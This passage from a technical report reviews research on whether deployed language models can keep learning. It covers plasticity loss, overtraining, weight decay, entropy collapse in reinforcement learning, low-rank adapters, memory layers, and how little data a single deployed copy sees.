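Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that, by the formula, plasticity loss begins after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Extending the formula to 100 billion weights gives about 81 trillion tokens, but such a model would be more than 300 times larger than any they tested. Varying the exponent by one standard error in either direction, while keeping the line through the middle of the data, gives a range of about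 36 to 180 trillion tokens for that model.

### What the onset means for a released model

The token count starts from random weights, so pretraining can take a model partway to the onset of plasticity loss, or past it, before release. Any text a deployed copy learns from adds to the count. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under the formula, the onset for a model of that size comes at about 10 trillion. If the formula holds at this scale, Llama-3-8B had passed its onset before Meta released it.

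The model could still learn. Researchers later made the 15,000 factual edits described earlier to it, and many people have fine-tuned it. The definition of onset helps explain this, because onset is the lowest point of the curve, where a model learns Vietnamese faster than at any other time. The model with 27 million weights reached its onset after 80 billion tokens. It took until 320 billion to become as slow at learning Vietnamese as it had been after the first cycle, and it was still learning the language then.

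A model that has lost some plasticity can also learn better than a new one. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a method for partly resetting a network, includes an experiment on continued pretraining of language models. Longer first-stage training made the second stage less effective. But resetting all the weights to random values gave worse results than continuing with the trained weights, because it erased everything the model had learned.

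The language experiment differs from commercial practice in ways that could shift the onset of plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it. They had 100 billion tokens per language, so runs longer than 20 cycles had to reuse text. This may have added to the later decline, but all eight onsets came before any text was reused.

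Whether loss of plasticity limits drift depends more on how fast plasticity declines than on when the decline starts. If each trillion tokens made a model 1% slower at learning, the model could keep changing for a very long time. The researchers did not fit a formula for the rate of decline, and the small effects in their experiment give little reason to expect that learning will soon stop.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

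Springer and colleagues studied the same question from the developer's side. They used OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published saved versions from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned these versions on examples of helpful conversation, choosing the best learning rate for each, and compared the results.

Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining always improved OLMo-1B before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, while a 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no sign of it up to 3 trillion.

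These figures are compatible with the onset formula, which gives 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger. They support it only weakly, because one group measured how fast models learned Vietnamese and the other measured how well models performed after fine-tuning.

The saved versions of OLMo also came from different points in a falling learning-rate schedule, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowering the rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the finished weights, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained.

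They explain how this could happen with a simplified network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the noise something new to disturb. With noise of size γ in a network of width d, learning one more feature changes the loss after noise by

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5, even with the noise, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Because the model learns strong features first, pretraining helps up to a point and then starts to hurt. Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights randomly, as this noise does, but the researchers prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task.

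Most of this harm is forgetting. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-million-weight model on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each. Very long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting general text for four of the tasks, but worse at the new task for only two. Those two cases fit the definition of lost plasticity. The loss in general text prediction is forgetting, because learning the new task did more damage to what the model had already learned.

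Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to sharpness, the steepest curvature in the table H from the formula for forgetting. In a simple network, gradient descent is stable only while sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the limit from 20 to 200. Sharpness tends to rise to this limit during training, so lowering the rate near the end of pretraining lets the model settle in a more sharply curved region, where further updates do more damage to old skills. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has proved this pattern holds for large language models.

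They describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones, which is close to the opposite of losing plasticity. Overtraining therefore supports the argument's first premise, about damage, more than its second. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the harm. Rofin and colleagues tested four models with 1 billion weights each and found that a model trained to the same loss on the new data kept more of its general ability when the rate was lower. But Springer and colleagues found that a very low rate could prevent a model from learning the new task well.

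### Stronger weight decay

Developers can also make a model easier to train further by changing how they pretrain it. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, in addition to the ordinary update:

new weight = updated weight − η × λ × old weight

Weight decay shrinks weights at each step, so a weight can stay large only if training keeps renewing it. Most developers set the decay coefficient, λ, to about 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no other updates would then keep 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. With λ at 1, it would keep less than 0.01%.

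Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights at different values of weight decay (λ), then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and refusing harmful requests. Models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight did best on the six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning when λ was 1.0, ten times the usual setting. For a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight, the best λ was 0.3.

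This last model had a lower pretraining loss at 0.1 than at 0.3, but the 0.3 version did better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the version with the lower pretraining loss would have picked the one that learned less well later. Han and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean this ability to keep learning, but they measure it by performance after fine-tuning, which also depends on what the model already knew. Better prior knowledge is an unlikely explanation here, because the version that did better had the worse pretraining loss.

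The study tested only one round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through many updates. Its summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), leaves open how well the method works in much larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues limited weight growth with the standard setting of 0.1 in their language experiment, and they suggest stronger limits as a possible remedy. Their formula for when plasticity loss begins describes one common way of training, and other settings might delay it.

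### How reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

Over a long run of reinforcement learning, a model's answers become less varied. Researchers measure variety with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible outputs, and p is the probability of each. In the earlier example with four answers, the model gave the two right answers probabilities of 40% and 10%. If each wrong answer had 25%, the entropy was 1.29. After reinforcement learning raised the right answers to 80% and 20%, it was 0.50. A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy. For language models, researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in an answer.

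Variety matters because this kind of training works by comparison. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. With groups of eight and an even chance of success on each answer, this happens in less than 1% of groups. If the model is confidently wrong and succeeds on only one attempt in a hundred, 92% of groups contain no right answer.

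In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming, without trying to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and continued towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 steps. This rapid fall is called entropy collapse.

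Rewarding an answer that was already likely concentrates probability on it, which lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare answer spreads probability out and raises entropy. Models tend to be most confident about answers that are right, so the first effect is usually stronger and entropy falls. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that updates lowering entropy consistently outweigh those raising it. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the answers.

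Across their models, Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R followed entropy closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 34% when entropy is 0.6, 43% at 0.3 and 48% at 0.1. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) equals 1 and accuracy is b − a, or 50%. Training can't raise accuracy above that while the model stays on this curve. For the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

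This is the clearest numerical ceiling in the research on continued training, but it applies only to a particular model and dataset when nobody controls entropy. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, since other groups have seen different patterns. They also reject the idea that reinforcement learning itself sets the limit.

They also found a way to improve performance past the plateau. A very small share of tokens, those with both high probability and high advantage, causes most of the fall in entropy. One of their methods, KL-Cov, penalises large changes at those tokens. On seven mathematics tests, a 32-billion-weight model averaged 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with ordinary GRPO, while a 7-billion-weight model averaged 40.6% and 38.6%, respectively. When the ordinary run levelled off, entropy was more than ten times higher with KL-Cov.

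### Runs that continued after a reset

Some apparent limits on what models can learn come from stopping training early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites a finding that researchers often end reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after only a few hundred steps, before the model has had time to find new ways of reasoning.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer effort at NVIDIA. The team took a 1.5-billion-weight model that already reasoned step by step and trained it further on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 hours of processor time. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles was superficial, because the original model had often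 put its answers in the wrong format.

Continuing the first run unchanged made the model suddenly worse at competitive programming. In other cases progress stopped. Like many developers, the researchers used a KL penalty to stop the model from moving too far from a frozen reference copy. This penalty grows as training proceeds and can cancel out further learning. To restore progress, they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's running averages, leaving the trained weights unchanged. Scores then began to improve again.

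Penalizing a model for moving away from a single fixed reference can keep it close to the version that testers examined. If developers repeatedly reset the reference to the current model, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each run but sets no fixed limit on the total.

The later gains didn't all come from the resets. The researchers also added instruction data in the third run, penalised answers that failed to end properly, and for a time doubled the number of answers per question. In the last run they doubled the context window, after which hard mathematics improved only slightly and other subjects improved more. They combined the KL penalty with another way of preserving entropy. A skilled team watched the results and intervened when they got worse, and an instance learning alone could not count on that help.

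Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. Liu, Diao and colleagues found a small penalty helpful, and suggest that this is because their starting model could already reason well. Both groups made progress beyond the point where ordinary training had stalled.

High entropy alone doesn't produce good learning. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that accuracy suffers both when entropy collapses and when it grows too large, since very random answers seldom contain useful reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved results by deliberately reducing entropy. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, low entropy sometimes meant that a model was settling on good answers. Clip-Cov, a second method from Cui and colleagues, slowed collapse in those runs but didn't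 prevent every kind. One run that used it improved early and then collapsed into short responses.

These results make the entropy formula a poor basis for predicting a permanent ceiling on accuracy, because developers can change the relationship between entropy and accuracy, though not yet reliably in every case.

### Whether narrowing is a loss of plasticity

A model with narrow answers may produce too few good examples to learn from, whereas a network that has lost plasticity learns poorly even from good examples. Some researchers describe both problems in the same words. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), for instance, presents a method that preserves variety and says it maintains "learning plasticity". This is fair in a broad sense, because in both cases earlier training has made later training less effective.

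A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose only one answer to a question is right, and the model gives it a probability p of 0.001. Each possible answer has its own score, and a higher score makes the answer more probable. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest changes that answer's score, on average, by

η × p × (1 − p)

which is about 0.001η. If someone instead shows the model the right answer and trains it to imitate that answer, the change is

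η × (1 − p)

or about 0.999η. The model and the learning rate are the same in both cases, but imitation has about a thousand times the effect. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a more general theoretical result that low entropy limits the size of the update in this kind of training.

The experiments also mostly point to a shortage of useful answers. NVIDIA's model kept its trained weights and continued to improve. It got better at following instructions even though instruction-following tasks were added only after two runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that variety falls faster on the kinds of questions used in training than on others, so the narrowing is partly specific to the subject. This evidence doesn't rule out some damage to the weights. NVIDIA's resets also cleared the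 optimizer's averages, which can contribute to loss of plasticity. A more direct test would train the narrowed model and an earlier copy to imitate the same new examples and compare how quickly they learn.

Narrowing therefore mainly limits what a model can discover through its own attempts. Better examples, or a method that keeps its answers varied, can reduce this limit. Without either, an instance that learned from its user's approval could stall early, but its behaviour would already have changed by then. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also links stronger entropy collapse to poorer calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a worse guide to whether it is right.

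## Low-rank adapters and other updates to part of a model

An operator can try to avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity by freezing the whole model and training a small addition to it. The usual addition is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which companies already offer commercially. Google, for example, lets Vertex AI customers adapt Gemini this way, according to Transformer. Other designs, still at the research stage, give a model parts that can change during use while much of the rest stays fixed.

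### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W turns one list of numbers, x, into another, Wx. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W contains.

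A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction to the output. If A condenses two inputs to the same 16 numbers, both get the same correction. This restricts what the adapter can learn, although training determines which 16 combinations of the incoming numbers A computes. B starts at zero, so at first the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did at release.

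Developers usually attach adapters to many matrices at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 adapters on every matrix contain about 3 million numbers in total, and rank-256 adapters contain 700 million. These figures come from *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025.

### What a frozen base protects

Deleting an adapter restores the released model exactly. This avoids the difficulty that Barez described of removing harmful patterns from ordinary weights.

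Freezing the base also protects plasticity. If an operator trains a new adapter for each month's work, each one starts from the same frozen weights and a correction of zero, so the hundredth adapter can learn as well as the first. The base model also avoids the prolonged training that gradually slowed learning in the experiment by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. If pretraining has already reduced the base model's plasticity, however, that loss affects every adapter.

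Separate adapters are practical to run. Thinking Machines notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory with a single copy of the base model and apply different ones to different requests at the same time. Each instance could therefore have its own adapter without its own copy of the whole model.

But separate adapters don't combine their skills into one model. Software has to choose an adapter for each request, and what the model learned in March doesn't help with the work in April if it is stored in a different adapter. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) found that adapters trained on different tasks overlapped substantially, and that an earlier adapter could often serve a later task. Their method decides during training whether to add an adapter or reuse existing ones. It needed 20% to 70% fewer active adapters and did at least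 as well as leading methods on standard tests.

An operator who wants all the learning in one place can keep training the same adapter, or can merge each finished adapter into the base by replacing W with W + BA and then start a new adapter from zero. Either choice reduces the protection.

### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The researchers used each method to train Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, with both a large body of raw text and a smaller set of questions and answers for each subject. They measured new skill with programming problems or school mathematics, and old abilities with three tests of common sense and science.

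| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, adapter | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The adapters had rank 256, except the one behind the 50.9% figure, which had rank 64. The new-skill scores are the best each method reached, so they don't always come from the same point in training as the scores for old abilities.

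Adapters trained on raw text learned clearly less than fully fine-tuned models. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best adapter was only about as good as a fully fine-tuned model after 4 billion. When trained on questions and answers, a high-rank adapter caught up, but adapters of the lower ranks that developers commonly use did not always. A rank-16 adapter reached 35.8% on the programming questions.

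Adapters preserved old abilities much better than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but hardly better after training on mathematics. They forgot less partly because they learned less, and higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. For the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning offered the better balance between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues also found that reproducing the weight changes from full fine-tuning would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which may explain why adapters learned less.

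*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison fairer by using models that had learned the new task equally well. Adapters usually still forgot less, but at high learning rates they could forget more than full fine-tuning did. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of old abilities with an ordinary adapter. Adding a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation improved the score on old abilities by roughly four percentage points.

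### When an adapter runs out of room

The later experiments by Thinking Machines show more precisely when adapters fall behind. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512 and many learning rates. High-rank adapters learned at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, and then their loss kept falling, but more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began.

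Adapters matched full fine-tuning only with the right settings. Their best learning rate was about ten times higher than that of full fine-tuning, and they fell behind when batches were very large. They also had to cover the feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the network's weights. Adapters on only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, did worse even when they had as many trainable weights.

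In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning, because each attempt at a problem provides only about one bit of information. So adapters can learn more than Transformer's account suggests, in which they work for small updates but not for larger changes of skill.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity directly by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and knowing a language doesn't help predict it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 504.

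In a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter. With the model frozen, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 bits per trained parameter, and one restricted to attention layers stored 2.03. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per trained parameter. What the base model had already learned made little difference. With one extra trainable parameter to scale the output, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per trained parameter on a random, untrained network and 2.96 on a pretrained one. An adapter might therefore still store new information on a base model that had lost plasticity, but these tests measured memorisation of random tokens, which is very different from learning a skill.

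These measurements give a rough estimate of how much an adapter for a larger model could store. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B contains about 44 million numbers, so it could store about 90 to 150 million bits. According to Thinking Machines, training text typically carries around one bit per token for a language model. The adapter could then memorise about 90 to 150 million tokens, and a rank-256 adapter about 1.4 to 2.4 billion. A model can learn useful patterns without memorising everything, so an adapter could probably train on more text than this before filling up.

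Limited storage could explain the results on raw text, since 20 billion tokens is about ten times what even a rank-256 adapter could memorise. But the rank-16 adapter also did badly on the programming questions, which came to only 73 million tokens, so storage can't be the whole reason that adapters sometimes learn less.

### Adapters trained on one task after another

Most of these comparisons involved training on only one task, so they don't show what happens over a long sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older and fairly small model that classifies text, on six tasks in turn. After each task, they merged the adapter into the base model and started a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell much faster than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks. Before every test, they retrained the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation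 into an answer, so a mismatch between the model and its old final layer can't fully explain the decline.

The researchers traced the problem to how adapters change a weight matrix. Any such matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing pieces, while adapters added strong new pieces unlike any of the old ones. The researchers call these new pieces intruder dimensions, and each adapter merged into the base model added more of them.

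To test whether these pieces cause forgetting, the researchers weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting, but it is less clear whether low rank always produces more of them. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that in a sequence of mixed tasks, lower-rank adapters left more of the strongest pieces closely matching the original ones. By its measure, the figure was 52% at rank 4, 18% at rank 64 and 4% at rank 896.

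Adapters may limit forgetting partly because they normally leave the output layer frozen, as well as because their updates are low-rank. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) examines this layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. When a model trains only on Korean, each step makes the Korean token that came next more probable and almost every other token less probable. If the output layer is trainable, its entries for tokens that never appear in the Korean text can drift a long way. In tests with rank-16 adapters and 40 million tokens of Korean, training the output layer multiplied forgetting by 23 in a Qwen model and by 16 in TinyLlama. Low rank still mattered, because TinyLlama forgot far more when the researchers froze its output layer and trained all its other weights at the same high learning rate.

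Changes to the output layer can also harm later learning. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, point out that the training error signal must pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. Over long training, the layer can become less responsive in directions that future tasks need, and restoring its earlier weights partly recovered the network's ability to learn. An adapter that does not change the output layer should avoid this cause of plasticity loss.

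*KeepLoRA* (2026) measures plasticity more directly. It compares a model's accuracy on a task learned alone with its accuracy on the same task learned after a sequence of others, testing right after the task is learned so that later forgetting can't affect the result. Models with ordinary adapters did worse when they learned the task after others, so adapters don't remove plasticity loss in this setting. A version that confined its updates to directions less important to earlier knowledge had a consistently smaller drop. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses "plasticity" more loosely, to mean the improvement in a model's score on the task it is training on.

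In the simplified networks analysed in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), raising the rank of an ordinary adapter helped it learn a second task but made it forget more of the first. If the second task depended on, say, five independent features, raising the rank above about five improved learning little but continued to increase forgetting. In a version that protected the first task, an adapter of rank below five could not fully learn the second. The number of features in a user's work is rarely known, so an operator would have to choose the rank by trial and error.

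Reinforcement learning gives more encouraging results. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a robot-control model with 7 billion weights kept learning tasks in sequence and forgot little when trained on-policy with a rank-32 adapter. The adapter had plenty of spare capacity, since it contained about 100 million weights and training used only 50,000 attempts.

A model's earlier training can still interfere with later training. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes 24-hour runs of reinforcement learning on five small models. At rank 256, two general models with 1.5 billion weights improved steadily, but a model of the same size that was already specialised in mathematics became unstable. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the specialisation caused the instability.

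Better methods might make merging less harmful. *Merge before Forget* (2025) proposes merging each new task into a single shared adapter. It points out that earlier merging methods generally need all the adapters at once, whereas a model learning in use acquires them one at a time. It describes merging adapters repeatedly in this way as little studied.

### Memory layers that change a few slots at a time

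In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a model with 1.3 billion weights that included a part designed for small updates. They replaced one feedforward block with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For every token, each of the memory layer's four lookups combines the contents of the 32 slots that best match the input.

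Each batch of text uses thousands of slots, and many of them also help with grammar or general knowledge. To avoid damaging those, the method updates only slots that the new text uses unusually often. It gives each slot a score:

score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log(1,001 / (n + 1))

Here n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text use the slot. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups in the new batch and is used in 10 of the ordinary batches has a score of 0.02 × 4.51, or 0.09. A slot that receives 4% of the lookups but is used in all 1,000 ordinary batches has a score of zero, so training leaves it unchanged.

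The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using reworded versions of each. With sparse memory updates, they changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step, or 0.05% of the memory. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with adapters and 11% with sparse memory updates, although the sparse method learned the new facts at least as well.

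The adapters' result depended partly on the training algorithm. The 71% loss came from an adapter trained with a version of Adam, while the sparse method did best with plain gradient descent. With plain gradient descent, the best adapter scored 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, about a third below the 0.14 scored by models that training had barely changed. But that adapter also learned the new facts less well, scoring 0.58, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Lin and colleagues report that sparse updates also caused less forgetting when all the methods used Adam.

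In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and the sparse method again matched the others with much less forgetting. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only factual learning, where looking things up is an obvious alternative, and have not yet tested skills such as programming.

The tests were also too short to show what happens when new facts repeatedly need slots that older facts already use. One pass through 1,000 facts, changing 500 slots at a time, can change at most half the memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pretraining, and reports quick learning with little forgetting. If that works on large models, developers could use the technique without training a new model from scratch.

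### Titans and Hope

The self-updating memory module in Google's Titans learns to associate pieces of the text with each other as the model reads, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay reviewing the design. When its prediction is badly wrong, it makes a larger gradient step. The older contents also fade. Leaving out a term that carries over part of the previous update, the rule is

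new memory = (1 − f) × old memory + update

where f is the forgetting rate, which the model adjusts according to its input. If f stayed at 1%, half of what a single update stored would be gone after 69 further updates. Fading makes room for new material but prevents the module from accumulating knowledge indefinitely.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test that scatters the necessary facts through a million tokens of text. This shows that it can retain facts from a very long document, which is different from improving over months of varied work.

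*Nested Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, generalises the idea. Its Hope design replaces each frozen feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One might update every 100 tokens and another every 10,000. Each block collects changes to its weights while it reads a stretch of text, then applies them at the end. The fast blocks pick up new material, while the slow ones preserve older knowledge for longer. Hope also replaces attention with a module like the one in Titans, which partly sets its own rates of learning and forgetting.

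The researchers also put the multi-speed blocks into an 8-billion-weight Llama model that keeps ordinary attention. In one test, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material supplied while the models were in use. Models using ordinary in-context learning became much worse at Manchu after learning Kalamang. A model with three levels of blocks did nearly as well as when it learned only one language. Two languages are too few to show whether the protection would last through hundreds of tasks.

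The conclusion of *Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural result of a network's limited capacity, and the paper doesn't claim to eliminate it. Updating at several speeds gives more control over what the model forgets and when.

These designs are far below the scale of leading models, which Thinking Machines describes as having more than a trillion weights and being pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. The table's last column compares each model with one that has exactly a trillion weights.

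| Design | What changes in use | Model size in main experiments | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory updates | A few memory slots | 1.3 billion | 0.13% |
| Titans | A memory module | up to 760 million | 0.08% |
| Hope | Almost all the weights | up to 1.3 billion | 0.13% |
| Hope's blocks added to Llama | The multi-speed blocks | 8 billion | 0.8% |

Another obstacle is the extra computation needed if every user's memory has different weights. A server normally saves computation by processing many users' requests through the same weights, and it would lose much of that saving. The problem is worse for Hope because almost all its weights can change. An operator can also reset the changing parts after each session, which stops the model from drifting from one session to the next.

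### Whether adapters limit drift

Separate adapters undermine the premise that every update damages something the model learned earlier, because detaching an adapter restores the original model. The model may still perform worse on other tasks while the adapter is attached. Starting a new adapter also avoids most of the decline in the ability to learn that the second premise predicts. An operator who trains one adapter indefinitely or keeps merging adapters into the base model loses at least part of both advantages.

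An adapter of fixed size has a limit, but the operator can raise it with little extra storage. At two bytes per number, a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 90 megabytes. A hundred of them would need 9 gigabytes, less than the model's 16 gigabytes. Merging also removes the restriction on rank. Adding together 256 independent rank-16 adapters can produce a change of rank 4,096, the maximum for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. In principle, the merged updates could then change that matrix in any way.

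An adapter's small size is also a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, so a few million numbers can hold a substantial improvement in skill. Testers who kept the released model could measure an adapter's effect by testing the model with and without it. But if a thousand instances each learned their own adapter, testers would have a thousand different models to test.

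## How much one deployed copy can learn from its own data

The argument's third premise is that one copy sees too little data during deployment to gain much from it. The premise is strongest for a copy that serves a single user, shares nothing with other copies and has nobody to prepare training material for it. Such a copy sees a tiny fraction of the text its developer used in pretraining, and its user rarely tells it whether its work was good. Simple arithmetic supports the premise, but some experiments have produced large gains from very little data, and pooling updates from many copies can avoid the limit.

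### The size of one copy's data

Suppose an instance reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day, about the length of a short novel. In a year it handles

100,000 × 365 = 36.5 million tokens

At that rate, it would need about 410,000 years to match the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama-3-8B. An agent on long programming tasks might use 10 million tokens a day, but it would still need about 4,100 years.

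The model can also learn little from many of these tokens, because it wrote a large share of them itself and much of the rest resembles text it has already seen. If a tenth of the tokens come from the user and the user's documents, the copy takes in 3.65 million tokens of outside material a year.

By the estimates in the previous section, a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model could memorise two and a half to four years of the copy's tokens. The onset formula predicts a loss of plasticity at trillions of tokens, and the copy's own training adds almost nothing to that count.

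A million such instances handle 36.5 trillion tokens a year between them, and would pass Llama-3-8B's total after 150 days.

### How little a reward tells the model

Token counts overstate how much a copy can learn by reinforcement learning, because the copy gets only one score for a whole attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with next-word prediction in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token then adds about 3 bits.

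If an automatic check only passes or fails an answer, the most that one attempt can tell the model is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

where p is the model's chance of success. This comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, and 0.08 bits at either 1% or 99%. As with GRPO, tasks that the copy nearly always passes or nearly always fails teach it very little.

The model may also have to generate many tokens to get that bit. Ord estimates that answering a hard mathematics question takes more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and that a long software task takes perhaps a million. On a task that long, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

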